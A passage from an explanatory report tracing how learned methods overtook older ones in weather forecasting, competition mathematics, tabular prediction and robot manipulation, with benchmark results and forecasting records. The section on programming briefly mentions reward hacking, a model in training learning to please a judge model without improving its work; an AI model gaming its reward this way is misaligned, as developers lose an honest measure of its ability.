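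Extreme weather was the learned models' main weakness. Several studies had found that physics models were better at forecasting record-breaking weather, as the example of the two towns would suggest. But those studies compared single forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared ensembles, which can show a severe storm in either town without averaging the two. Learned ensembles clearly beat ECMWF's physics ensemble on extreme heat in every region and at every range examined, and missed fewer records. This suggests that much of the earlier weakness came from comparing single forecasts. The study covers only heat over land, however, so it does not show how well learned models forecast extreme rain or the strongest winds. NOAA was still working to improve its own models' hurricane forecasts.

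Learned models still depended on the methods they were outperforming. AIFS trains on ERA5 and ECMWF's operational records, and its forecasts start from conventional data assimilation. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (November 2026) described a prototype without this dependence, which trains on observations alone and forecasts directly from the latest 30 hours of them. The prototype used only a limited selection of the available observations, and ECMWF had not put it into regular service.

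### Why these classes opened quickly

Learned methods took about four years in each field to go from early results to beating the established methods, from 2014 to 2018 for proteins and from 2018 to 2022 for weather. Both fields already had archives of data, and collecting either one from scratch would have delayed a team's start by many years. Laboratories had deposited protein structures in a public database for decades, and Rothman (2023) stresses in *Starting at Go* that AlphaFold was built on this work. Pangu-Weather used 341,880 gap-free hourly records of the atmosphere from ERA5.

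ECMWF made ERA5 by combining past observations with its physics model. NOAA's Daryl Kleist attributes much of the skill of learned forecasts to training on data of this kind. In speech recognition, too, the older method helped train its replacement, because Gaussian systems labelled the recordings on which the networks trained.

Specialists accepted the results sooner because both fields had agreed tests. CASP's entrants could not have seen the answers, and weather centres already compared their errors every day, so the results were hard to dismiss. The weather test may also have helped the networks, because researchers could train them to reduce almost the same error they would be judged on.

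But a good archive and a good test were not enough to open either class of tasks. CASP had run for more than twenty years before 2018, and researchers had tried neural networks on proteins for much of that time with little benefit. The archives and tests do explain why the wins came soon after suitable networks and chips appeared.

### The four dates

| | Protein structure | Weather up to ten days ahead |
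|---|---|---|
| Core method published | 2015 to 2017 | 2017 to 2021 |
| Data and computing power available | about 2017 | about 2018 |
| First beat the incumbent | 2018 | 2022 |
| Became the standard tool | 2021 | 2025, beside the physics model |

The first AlphaFold won on the hardest protein targets in 2018, and its core method was the very deep convolutional network of 2015. AlphaFold 2, built on the transformer of 2017, predicted structures with close to laboratory accuracy in 2020. The lag between method and win is three years whichever system is counted.

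The range for weather runs from the transformer to the image version that Pangu-Weather adapted. The second date is a judgement based on the 2016 launch of ERA5 and the chips available in the following years. The last date is the least settled because forecasters at the leading centres use learned models every day, but *Beyond Resolution* (2025), a study of weather data for Alpine renewable energy, describes ECMWF's physics model as the operational backbone of European forecasting.

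## Mathematics and multi-step reasoning, 2021 to 2026

By 2020, large transformers could do most of the written tasks that researchers set them, but they were very poor at mathematics. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test of 12,500 problems from high school contests, and the best model in the paper solved 6.9% of them. Fifteen months later, the record was 50.3%. By 2025, models were solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, at gold-medal level. Experienced forecasters had thought both advances very unlikely.

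### Why the models of 2021 failed

One MATH problem concerns Tom, who owns six marbles. Three are yellow and look exactly alike, and the other three are red, green and blue. The solver must count the different groups of two that he can pick. The answer is 7, because there is one group with two yellow marbles and six with two different colours. The arithmetic is trivial, but the solver has to notice that the yellow marbles are interchangeable and split the problem into two cases.

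A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each word it writes. If it has to answer at once, it must fit all its reasoning into a few passes through its layers. If it writes out a solution first, it can use its earlier steps as notes. But when Hendrycks and colleagues had GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, do this, its accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that one wrong step led to others. GPT-2 also had trouble following correct steps. When a smaller version was given all of a correct solution except the final answer, it got the answer right only about 40% of the time.

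Another difficulty was that mathematics makes up a small share of online text. Extra training on millions of exercises let the smallest GPT-2 match a model with 130 times as many parameters but without this training.

Making the models bigger barely raised their MATH scores. GPT-2 scored 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9% with 15 times as many. If each further 15-fold increase added 1.5 points, reaching 40% would take about 22 more increases, or roughly 10³⁵ parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues published the same figure, called it impractical and concluded that the field needed new algorithms. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 out of 20 MATH problems right (40%) in an hour, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist got 18 (90%).

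### Step-by-step prompting

The first new technique needed no training. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a few worked examples in front of each question. An ordinary prompt of this kind shows pairs of questions and answers, and a chain-of-thought prompt adds the reasoning between them, as the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) explains. One example asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys two cans of 3. The prompt gives the steps (he started with 5, two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11) before the answer, and the model then writes similar steps for the new question.

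Given eight examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, set a record on GSM8K, a set of word problems for schoolchildren. Its score rose from 18% to 57%, slightly above that of a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained for the task and paired with a second network to check its answers.

Written steps did harm in 2021 but helped in 2022, and the main reason is probably model size. Wei and colleagues found that written steps help only in sufficiently large models, and PaLM had 360 times as many parameters as the GPT-2 that did worse with them. Hendrycks and colleagues had also tested GPT-3, which was much larger than GPT-2, but they left the worked solutions out of its prompts to save space. They may have come close to finding the effect themselves.

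### Technical text and voting

Google announced Minerva on 30 June 2022. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how they built it by training PaLM, a general language model, further on technical text. The extra training raised PaLM's score on MATH from 8.8% to 33.6%.

The rest of the gain came from voting, in which Minerva wrote many solutions to each problem and the researchers took the most common final answer. Mistakes tend to lead to different answers, so the correct answer can be the most common even if most of the solutions are wrong. Voting raised the score to 50.3%, and Minerva used no calculator or other outside tool. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026), a study of engineering questions, also attributes Minerva's results largely to chain-of-thought prompting and selecting answers from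 many samples.

Minerva had about 5 × 10¹¹ parameters, far fewer than the 10³⁵ in the extrapolation. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that mathematics needed better methods, but those methods were fairly simple and arrived within fifteen months.

### The forecasts for MATH

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group built MATH, commissioned forecasts of the best score on it through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The 60 to 70 participants expected a best score of 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was far outside their 90% range (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). Their central forecasts were 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, so progress they had expected to take four years took less than one.

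The prizes were small, and Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express. But neither problem applied to a second forecast, which Steinhardt bought for about $2,500 from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record. Samotsvety thought there was about a 75% chance that the best score would still be below 50.3% in 2026. Steinhardt had found the Hypermind forecasts surprisingly optimistic, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

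Forecasts improved once the new methods were public. In July 2022 Steinhardt predicted the record for June 2023, which turned out to be 69.6%. The result was slightly below the middle of his range, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better. The forecasters of 2021 had extrapolated from models that answered without useful intermediate steps, much as the Go experts of 2014 had extrapolated from programs without deep networks.

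### Training on answers that a program can check

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its reasoning but does not improve that reasoning. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, still made arithmetic mistakes and lost track of its reasoning in long solutions. The next step was to apply reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used for AlphaGo, to the written reasoning.

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. On that year's AIME, a qualifying exam for the American math Olympiad team, it averaged 74%, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time. OpenAI revealed little about how it trained o1. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, and described how it trained the model.

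One training step of DeepSeek's method, with Tom's marbles as the problem and invented results, goes as follows:

1. The model writes several solutions, say four. Some randomness in its choice of words makes them differ. The final answers are 7, 15, 6 and 15. (Treating the yellow marbles as distinct gives 15, and forgetting the yellow pair gives 6.)
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward r of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.
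3. The program works out how much better or worse each solution did than the group, by calculating its advantage: A = (r − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct solution gets +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make every word of the correct solution slightly more likely and every word of the others slightly less likely. Limits on the size of the change stop the model from moving too far at once.

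Nobody has to grade the reasoning, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound argument, but over many thousands of problems, habits that lead to correct answers earn more rewards. If all four solutions are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The training problems therefore have to be ones the model solves sometimes but not always, which is one reason the method has to start with a capable model.

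DeepSeek first tried this on a pretrained model that had seen no specially prepared worked solutions. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. Its solutions grew much longer during training, and it began to check its work and go back when an approach failed. For the finished version, DeepSeek-R1, the company added some readable worked examples, partly because the first model tended to mix languages. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on a sample of 500 MATH problems.

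Mathematics meets the requirements that had limited AlphaGo's method to games. An answer key gives an exact score, attempts use only computing time, and no simulator is needed because the whole task is writing the solution.

### The Olympiad forecasts

Olympiad problems are much harder than most of those in MATH, and contestants have to write full proofs. In 2022, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting study of threats to humanity, predicted when an AI would win a gold medal. The organisers' original report, introduced in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, divided the participants into experts on the various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

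AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. For the level that models reached on the MATH benchmark, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.3% and experts 21.4%. These figures come from a 2025 review, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers 169 participants and the 38 questions settled by then.

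An event with a probability of 2.3% sometimes happens, so one miss proves little. The MATH and Olympiad questions aren't two independent misses either, because the same advances decided both. But the tournament ran until October 2022, months after Minerva, and superforecasters still thought a gold medal by 2025 extremely unlikely, even though a participant cited the MATH result as a warning not to underestimate progress.

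People who followed AI closely were also doubtful. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the AI risk writers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky recorded their odds that a system able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano, who expected fairly smooth progress, gave less than 8%, and Yudkowsky, who expected sudden jumps, gave more than 16%.

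In 2024 DeepMind came within a point of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad using AlphaProof, which learned to write proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and a separate program for geometry. People had to translate the problems into the formal language, and the system took days to solve some of them. The 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. Each solved five of the six problems, and all the gold-level models failed on the sixth, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). In July 2026 several systems got full marks.

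### FrontierMath Tier 4

Researchers needed harder tests. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, commissioned FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems whose answers a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems that could take a specialist weeks to solve.

| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | about 5% | Original |
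| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

The 13% comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and represents six problems. Two runs of GPT-5 Pro solved eight between them, so a single score can miss some of what a model can do. The 38% comes from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds the last figure up to 98%.

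The last two rows can't be compared directly, because Epoch AI issued a corrected version of FrontierMath on 12 June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of its problems. The new Tier 4 has 43 problems. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, the main scores leave out two public ones. A score of 97.6% therefore fits 40 correct answers out of 41.

The errors can't explain most of the rise since July 2025. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and no model could get credit for them, a score of 5% on the whole set would have been about 9% on the sound problems. But the same adjustment would raise GPT-5.4 Pro's score from 38% to about 65%, so a good part of the last jump may come from the corrections.

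Another reason for caution is that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI. The difference could be chance, but it gives no sign that access raised the score. Epoch AI also lets models search the web and run code, whereas the MATH forecasts ruled out even calculators.

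Forecasters missed this result as well. In May 2026, traders on Manifold's play-money market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of the year. They considered 60% to 80% the most likely range. The corrections may explain some of their error.

### A new breakthrough, or scaling?

The case for scaling is that nearly every ingredient was old. The models were transformers pretrained on text, and the training rule that makes successful solutions more likely is based on one published in 1992. Much of the progress between Minerva and o1 also came from larger and better-trained models. MATH scores rose by roughly 18 points in the year to June 2023. Steinhardt estimated that GPT-4's size, its training data and a better balance between the two added 11 points, that training it on step-by-step solutions that had reached correct answers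 added 8, and that less specialised mathematical training lowered the score by 1.

In 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University gave models hundreds of attempts at each problem and found that the versions without reinforcement learning solved at least as many problems as the versions with it. They argued that the training makes a model better at finding solutions that were already within its reach. However, the models were much smaller than the leading ones, and with hundreds of attempts at a short answer, some successes will be lucky guesses.

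On the other hand, the trend that Hendrycks and colleagues measured in 2021 implied that no practical increase in model size would solve MATH. Written steps, technical text and reinforcement learning changed the outcome with models of ordinary size for their time. The forecasts support the same conclusion, since they failed when the method changed and became accurate again once the new method was known.

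The two accounts are compatible if the benefit of step-by-step reasoning depends on model size. Researchers had to invent the method, and scaling made it useful. It made a model with 1.5 billion parameters worse and one with 540 billion much better, like the crossing curves that Dotan and Milli describe.

This was a breakthrough by the definition used for the earlier cases, which counts a new training recipe that changes what is possible. It is safest to count chain-of-thought prompting and training on checkable answers as one breakthrough, because the second trains the reasoning that the first elicited. Under a stricter definition that counts only new network designs, this class of tasks opened without a breakthrough. That definition would lower the rate of breakthroughs but make it more plausible that scaling alone could open new classes.

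### Programming, and tasks without an answer key

Programming was the obvious next use, because a computer can run a program and test whether it works. DeepSeek trained R1 on coding problems as well as mathematics, and the model did very well in programming contests. It improved much less at changing large software projects, where tests take longer to run and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning. Later models closed much of this gap, and OpenAI claims leading results for GPT-6 Astra in software engineering and operating a computer.

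Skill in software doesn't fully carry over to mathematics. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Anthropic's Claude models have consistently done better on software tests, and worse on mathematics, than expected from their overall scores. The gap in mathematics may be narrowing.

Progress is harder to establish where no program can check the answer. When OpenAI asked people to compare an early version of o1 with GPT-4o, they preferred o1 for mathematics and coding but not for some writing tasks. A developer can use a second model to judge an essay or a piece of advice, but the model in training may learn to score well with the judge without improving its work. DeepSeek avoided such judges for its reasoning problems for this reason.

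The Olympiad results suggest that the method can extend somewhat beyond problems with a numerical answer, since markers have to read a proof rather than check a number against an answer key. It is less clear whether it extends to original research. Planned Obsolescence predicted in January 2026 that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, after AI had proved dozens of specialised theorems, it judged that the prediction had failed, but on a closer look it found the case ambiguous.

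The shortage of good tests also makes the spread hard to measure. Epoch AI argues that designers of new reasoning benchmarks will have to give up at least one familiar feature, such as short tasks or easy grading. Until they do, published scores will mostly cover problems that suit this training best.

### The four dates

| | Competition mathematics | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Core method published | 2022 | Chain-of-thought prompting |
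| Data and computing power available | about 2020 | GPT-3, probably large enough for written steps to help |
| First beat the incumbent | 2022 | Minerva |
| Became the standard tool | 2025 | Reasoning models from several companies |

The incumbent method was unusually weak. Computer algebra programs could solve equations, but someone had to turn the problem into equations first, so the best earlier automatic score on MATH was 6.9%, also from language models. If the threshold were instead the gold medallist's score of 90%, the third date would be 2024, when the first reasoning models passed it.

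The main ideas in speech and vision existed about twenty years before there was enough data and computing power to make them work. In mathematics, a large enough model existed about two years before anyone showed how to use it this way, and the new class of tasks opened within six months of the method's publication.

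## Tables of data, where older methods held on

By 2017, deep networks had become the standard method for speech, images and translation, but in 2022 most people who made predictions from tables still used decision trees. Each row in such a table is a case, such as a loan applicant or a hospital patient, and each column records one fact about it. A program learns from past cases with known outcomes, then predicts the outcome for new ones.

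Tables were a harder next step than they looked, even though they already consist of numbers and categories and their predictions are simple to score. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* that what a network learns from one table is hard to reuse on the next. A word means much the same thing in different documents, while the number 40 may be an age in one table and a temperature in another. Most tables are also small. On OpenML, a public collection, 76% have fewer than 10,000 rows.

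### Gradient-boosted trees

A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions. For a loan, the first question might be whether the applicant earns less than 20,000 a year, and the next whether they have missed a payment. Each route through the questions ends in a prediction, such as a 30% chance of default.

A single tree is crude, so gradient boosting adds up many small ones, each trained on the errors that the earlier trees left:

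new prediction = old prediction + η × output of the next tree

The step size η is a small number, say 0.1, which limits the influence of any one tree. If a house sold for 300,000 and the trees so far predict 250,000, the next tree learns to predict the missing 50,000. If it predicts this exactly, the overall prediction rises by 5,000, leaving 45,000 for later trees to predict.

Gradient-boosted trees date from 2001. Faster versions followed, including XGBoost in 2016 and CatBoost in 2018. Boosted trees were therefore an established, well-refined method by the time deep networks began to compete with them, as Gaussian mixtures were in speech recognition.

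### The comparison of 2022

Researchers had proposed many neural networks for tables and usually claimed that these matched or beat tree-based methods. The claims often rested on a few datasets and failed on new ones. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared three tree-based methods with four networks, two of them transformers, on a larger set of 45 datasets covering subjects such as credit, house prices and particle physics. It limited training to 10,000 rows, removed missing values, and tried about 400 settings of each method on each dataset.

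Trees did better than networks however much tuning the researchers allowed, and they trained faster. Most of the gap remained when the researchers used only numerical columns, so it didn't come mainly from columns that contain categories, such as job titles. Many people had blamed those columns because a network has to turn categories into numbers.

To find other causes, they altered the tables and watched how the gap changed. They identified three:

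- **Irregular patterns.** The risk of default might jump at a certain income, which a tree can capture with one question, while networks tend to learn smooth curves. When the researchers smoothed the outcomes in the training data, trees became much less accurate and networks barely changed. This suggests that the networks had been missing the irregular detail all along.
- **Uninformative columns.** Boosted trees lost little accuracy when the researchers removed up to half of the columns, starting with the least useful, so many columns carried little information. Adding columns of random numbers hurt plain networks more than it hurt trees.
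- **The meaning of each column.** Suppose a table replaces age and income with their sum and their difference. The information is all still there, but each column now mixes two meanings. When the researchers mixed all the columns in a similar way, the networks overtook the trees. A plain network mixes its inputs from the start, so it gains nothing from receiving them separately, and it has to untangle the useful columns before it can ignore the rest.

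Grinsztajn and colleagues presented these findings as challenges for anyone designing a neural network for tables. They left open whether trees would also outperform neural networks on very small or very large tables.

### A network trained on artificial tables

In the same month, July 2022, *TabPFN* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2022) introduced a different approach, a transformer that could classify the rows of a small table in less than a second. It was only competitive with the best existing methods, and it struggled with missing values and uninformative columns. The 2025 paper in *Nature* describes a much stronger version.

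TabPFN learns from artificial tables, which a program generates as follows:

1. The program draws a random diagram of causes, in which some variables influence others.
2. It feeds random numbers into the starting variables and passes them along the arrows. Each arrow applies a randomly chosen operation, such as a small neural network, a decision tree or a rule that turns numbers into categories, and adds some noise. One pass through the diagram produces one row.
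3. It picks some variables as the table's columns and another as the outcome to predict. It may also add complications, such as missing values.
4. It hides the outcome in some rows, and the transformer trains by predicting it from the rest of the table.

The team repeated this with around 100 million tables, which took two weeks on eight graphics cards. A user gives the finished network a real table of past and new cases, and it predicts all the missing outcomes in a single pass, without changing its weights. GPT-3 similarly picks up a task from a few examples in its instructions.

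In statistical terms, the network approximates an average over all the processes φ that could have produced the table:

p(outcome | new row, table) = Σ p(outcome | new row, φ) × p(φ | table)

Processes that fit the past cases well get more weight. The method can work well only if the artificial tables resemble real ones.

The artificial tables contained the difficulties that Grinsztajn and colleagues had identified. Some columns were unrelated to the outcome, and the decision trees in the diagrams produced sudden jumps. The network could therefore learn from examples how to handle these problems. The team also adapted the transformer so that each cell exchanges information with the other cells in its row and then with those in its column, which keeps the columns distinct.

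### The results of January 2025

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. CatBoost was the strongest tree method with standard settings. The table gives average scores, rescaled on each dataset so that the best method gets 1 and the worst 0.

| Task | TabPFN | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a category, standard settings | 0.939 | 0.752 |
| Predicting a category, tuned | 0.952 | 0.822 |
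| Predicting a number, standard settings | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Predicting a number, tuned | 0.968 | 0.875 |

The rescaling makes the gaps look larger than they would in ordinary units, so a difference of 0.187 does not mean that TabPFN got 19% more cases right. CatBoost won on some individual datasets, but TabPFN's lead was consistent. On classification tasks, it needed an average of 2.8 seconds to beat methods tuned for four hours. It also led on the 2022 benchmark, where trees had done so well.

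Hollmann and colleagues still recommended boosted trees for larger tables and for predicting numbers that vary very irregularly. Once trained, boosted trees also make predictions much faster. With 10,000 past cases and 10 columns, TabPFN took 0.2 seconds to predict one new case, while CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, took 0.0002 seconds. A bank checking card payments as they happen might prefer CatBoost.

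### Do trees still lead?

Later benchmarks broadly confirm TabPFN's advantage on small tables, but several involve people with a stake in the result. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51, after rejecting duplicates, tables that came from images and other unsuitable cases. TabPFN won by a large margin on the 33 datasets within its size limits. Some of the researchers had helped create TabPFN, and one was affiliated with Prior Labs, the company that develops it.

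Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had no such connection. *OmniTabBench* covers 3,030 datasets, 1,815 of them small enough for the 2025 version of TabPFN. On these, TabPFN came first 34.5% of the time, ordinary networks 33.9% and boosted trees 31.6%. This near tie probably understates TabPFN's strength, because the researchers counted the best score from several kinds of tree and several networks, but used only one TabPFN. TabPFN had the best average rank of any single model. But all the models ran on standard settings, and tuning usually helps trees and ordinary networks more. Trees did best on tables with lopsided columns, in which a few values lie far from the rest.

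Jiang and colleagues also found that rankings could change considerably when they sampled fewer than 50 datasets. The 2022 comparison used 45, so the choice of datasets may explain some of the earlier disagreement between studies.

By 2026 other groups had built similar models, known as tabular foundation models. One, *TabICLv2* (2026), also learns from artificial tables. Its developers include Varoquaux, a co-author of the 2022 paper in favour of trees, and Grinsztajn is now the first author of the report on TabPFN-3. Mindfulmodeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports that these newer models win about 83% of the time on TabBench V2, a set of 189 classification tasks run by the Paris company NeuralkAI. Trees tended to win there on smaller tables with many category columns and on two-category tasks with more than about 44,000 rows.

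*Beyond IID* (2026) gives the most detailed account of where foundation models still fall short, comparing 11 methods on 142 datasets. Foundation models clearly won on half of the datasets and matched the best older method on another 20%. They were reliably at a disadvantage when they had more than 100,000 rows to learn from, or when they had to predict for a group that was absent from the training data, such as patients at a new hospital.

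The evidence on large tables conflicts. Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues (2026) report in *TabPFN-3* that their model beats boosted trees tuned for eight hours on tables with up to a million rows and 200 columns. *Beyond IID* finds that the same model performs far worse than the older methods on 22 datasets with more than 100,000 rows. The two papers share several authors, so rivalry can't explain the difference, and the choice of datasets probably matters. An unfavourable result from people connected with the product deserves some extra weight, so for now it is safer to treat large tables as a task not yet opened to newer methods.

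The advantage is also uncertain for hospital records. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* finds no general advantage for the new models.

### Why the class stayed closed for so long

Deep learning was slower to displace older methods on tables than on images because each new network had to learn from a single, often small table, with no equivalent of ImageNet or the text of the web to prepare it. TabPFN's developers got round this by training on artificial tables, once they had found a way to make them realistic enough. In 2013 a forecaster could easily have expected tables to follow images within a few years, since deep learning was the dominant method, the tests were simple, and businesses had plenty of reason to pay for better predictions.

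Training data was probably the main obstacle, but not the only one. Erickson and colleagues found that ordinary networks, trained separately on each table, could also equal or beat boosted trees if they were carefully tuned and the predictions of several versions of each network were averaged. Without the averaging, CatBoost still came first. Better training techniques had narrowed the gap even without artificial tables, though they required more computation.

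Adoption of newer methods has been slower than benchmark scores suggest. *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025), a survey, notes that tree-based models train quickly, tolerate noisy data and are easier to explain. Erickson and colleagues think people most often prefer tree-based models because the software for them is better maintained.

But commercial interest in the new models is growing. The business software company SAP bought Prior Labs for more than €1 billion, according to Tech.eu's *SAP acquires Prior Labs just 18 months after launch in €1B+ deal* (2026). In September, SAP began offering TabPFN-3.5 to its customers (SAP, 2026). SAP now has an interest in promoting the model, and neither announcement shows how many users have stopped using trees.

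### The four dates

| | Prediction from tables |
|---|---|
| Core method published | 2022 |
| Data and computing power available | about 2018 |
| First beat the incumbent | 2025, on tables of up to 10,000 rows |
| Became the standard tool | not by late 2026 |

The second date is unusual because nobody had to collect the data. The transformer existed by 2017, and TabPFN was trained on a consumer graphics card model from 2018, so a university group could have built something like it several years earlier. As in mathematics, the resources were available before anyone had worked out how to use them.

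The win came about two and a half years after the method's publication, but more than twelve years after AlexNet. Small tables meet the definition because neural networks have beaten tree-based methods on them and other researchers have reproduced the result. Very large tables and predictions for unfamiliar groups don't yet meet it. In a base rate, TabPFN's training recipe can count as one breakthrough that opened part of a class.

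## Robot manipulation, the slow case

Robot manipulation means picking up, moving, folding, opening or assembling physical objects. TabPFN made up for a shortage of real data tables by using artificial ones, and robotics researchers have tried something similar with simulated objects. They have also recorded very large numbers of real movements. Neither approach has yet produced a robot that reliably does ordinary chores in a home it has never entered.

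Factories have used robot arms for manipulation since the 1960s. The established method is a program that repeats fixed movements on parts that arrive in known positions. It is fast and precise, but it may fail if a part is a few centimetres out of place. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* cites an industry count of five million industrial robots at work in 2025. Epoch AI excluded the large majority of industrial robots from its assessment of autonomous robots because they follow scripts or a person controls them remotely. In homes, people still do most chores.

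### Learned grasping

Deep learning first did well at picking things up. In a study Google researchers reported in 2016, up to 14 robot arms made about 800,000 attempts to grasp household objects from bins over two months. A convolutional network took a camera image and a possible gripper movement, then predicted the chance that the movement would end in a successful grasp. The program compared many possible movements, began the best one, and repeated the process with a new image. In the hardest test it failed 18% of the time, compared with 34% for a version that used only a single image taken before moving.

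In 2018, a second Google system used Q-learning, the method behind the Atari player. After about 580,000 attempts, it picked up unfamiliar objects 96% of the time. A group at Berkeley also got good results by training on millions of simulated grasps.

Grasping suited these methods because it has some of the features that made Go and video games tractable. An attempt takes seconds, a failure does almost no harm, and the robot can score itself by checking whether its gripper is holding something. Folding a shirt takes much longer, and the result is harder to score automatically.

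### OpenAI's robot hand

In 2019 OpenAI trained a neural network to solve a Rubik's cube with a human-like robot hand. An ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and the network had to carry out the turns without dropping the cube. It learned in a simulator, with about 13,000 years of simulated practice.

No simulator reproduces a real hand exactly, so OpenAI randomly varied the size of the cube, the friction of the fingers and many other properties of the simulation, and widened the ranges whenever the network performed well. OpenAI hoped that a network able to handle all these variations would also work on the real hand.

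The hand succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts with scrambles that took 15 turns to undo, and in 2 of 10 with the hardest scrambles, which took 26. With so few attempts, the true success rate on the hardest scrambles could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. In these tests, sensors inside the cube reported the positions of its faces. The hand was a striking demonstration of skill learned in simulation, but the network had learned to handle only one kind of object. By 2021 OpenAI had closed its robotics group, and its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba explained that progress was faster in fields with plentiful data.

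### How a model turns words and images into movement

Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) took a different approach, starting from a model that had already learned from pictures and text on the web. A program of this kind is called a vision-language-action model. It produces an action as follows:

1. The program divides the camera picture into patches and the instruction, say "put the cup on the shelf", into word pieces. It turns each patch and word piece into a list of numbers.
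2. A transformer combines these lists using attention, so the patches that show the cup can influence how the model uses the word "cup".
3. The model writes out a movement as if it were text. It divides the range of each part of the movement, such as the sideways shift of the gripper, into 256 steps and writes the number of a step. If the range runs from 10 cm left to 10 cm right, a shift of 3 cm to the right is step 166.
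4. The robot makes this small movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the process repeats.

People steer robots through tasks by remote control, and the model learns to predict the movements they made. Google spent 17 months collecting about 130,000 such demonstrations with 13 robots, then trained RT-2 on these and web data. In Google's own tests, RT-2 succeeded on 62% of tasks with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or surroundings, compared with 32% for its predecessor. The web data helped RT-2 recognise objects and interpret instructions, but it did not give the robot new physical skills.

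Writing out numbers one at a time is slow, and the largest version of RT-2 could choose only one to three movements a second. Later models add a smaller network, often called an action expert, that produces a whole stretch of movement at once. In π0, released in 2024 by the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence, this network starts from random numbers and corrects them in ten steps:

new movement = old movement + v / 10

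Here v is the network's estimate of the difference between a good movement and the random starting point. If the starting value is 8 cm and the right value is 3 cm, v should be −5 cm, and ten corrections of −0.5 cm bring the value to 3 cm. Different starting points can lead to different movements, which is useful when a task has more than one solution. For example, a robot can reach around a vase on either side, but the average of the two routes would knock the vase over.

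Figure's *Helix*, a model for humanoid robots, also separates understanding from movement. A slower network interprets the scene and the instruction, and a fast one sends commands to the robot 200 times a second. In 2025, Google DeepMind followed RT-2 with Gemini Robotics, which builds on its general-purpose Gemini models.

### Demonstrations

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) argues that the main difficulty is now getting robots to do even simple tasks in new places or with new objects. Agility is less of a problem, since robots can already dance and fold laundry. A video of a successful attempt is weak evidence that a robot can handle new settings, because it doesn't show how often the robot fails or how closely the scene resembles its training.

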